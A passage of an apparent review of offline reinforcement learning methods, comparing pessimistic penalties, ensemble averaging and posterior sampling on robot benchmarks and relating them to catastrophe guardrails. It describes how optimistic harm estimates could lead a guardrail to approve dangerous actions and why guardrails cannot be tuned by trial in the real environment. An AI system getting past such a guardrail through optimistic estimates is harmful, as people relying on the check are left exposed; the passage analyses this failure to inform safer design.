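Strong penalties reduced the average score in every group, but some tasks benefited greatly. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best penalty size varied by task.

The best pessimistic methods had higher average scores than the averaging system in both walking and running benchmarks (83.6 against 80.1 and 73.3 against 64.7), so the results do not show that averaging is better in general. Across all 33 datasets, the averaging system was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 with poor data or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with better data and narrow coverage.

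In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent on world models drawn at random from a weighted set of ten. Their method averaged 91.2 on 18 datasets, compared with 88.2 and 68.0 for two pessimistic methods that plan against a worst-case opponent. The 20-point gap between the two pessimistic methods suggests that how designers implement pessimism matters at least as much as whether they use it. The new method is also cautious, because it penalises the agent for departing from the recorded behaviour.

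Lin and colleagues also report that their models consistently predicted higher rewards than the agent earned. The agent still performed well, since it only had to choose good actions. A guardrail compares its estimate with a fixed threshold, so similarly optimistic harm estimates could make it approve dangerous actions.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) evaluates policies with a pessimistic subset of an ensemble of models, and proves that if the size of the subset stays fixed, the expected value of a policy never rises as the ensemble grows. A designer can therefore make such an agent more pessimistic by training more models on the same data.

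Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses, but the right size for it is hard to find. Following common practice, they tuned other settings of their system by running the trained agents in the real test environment and keeping whatever worked best. Designers of a guardrail against catastrophes cannot tune it this way, because failed trials would cause the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.
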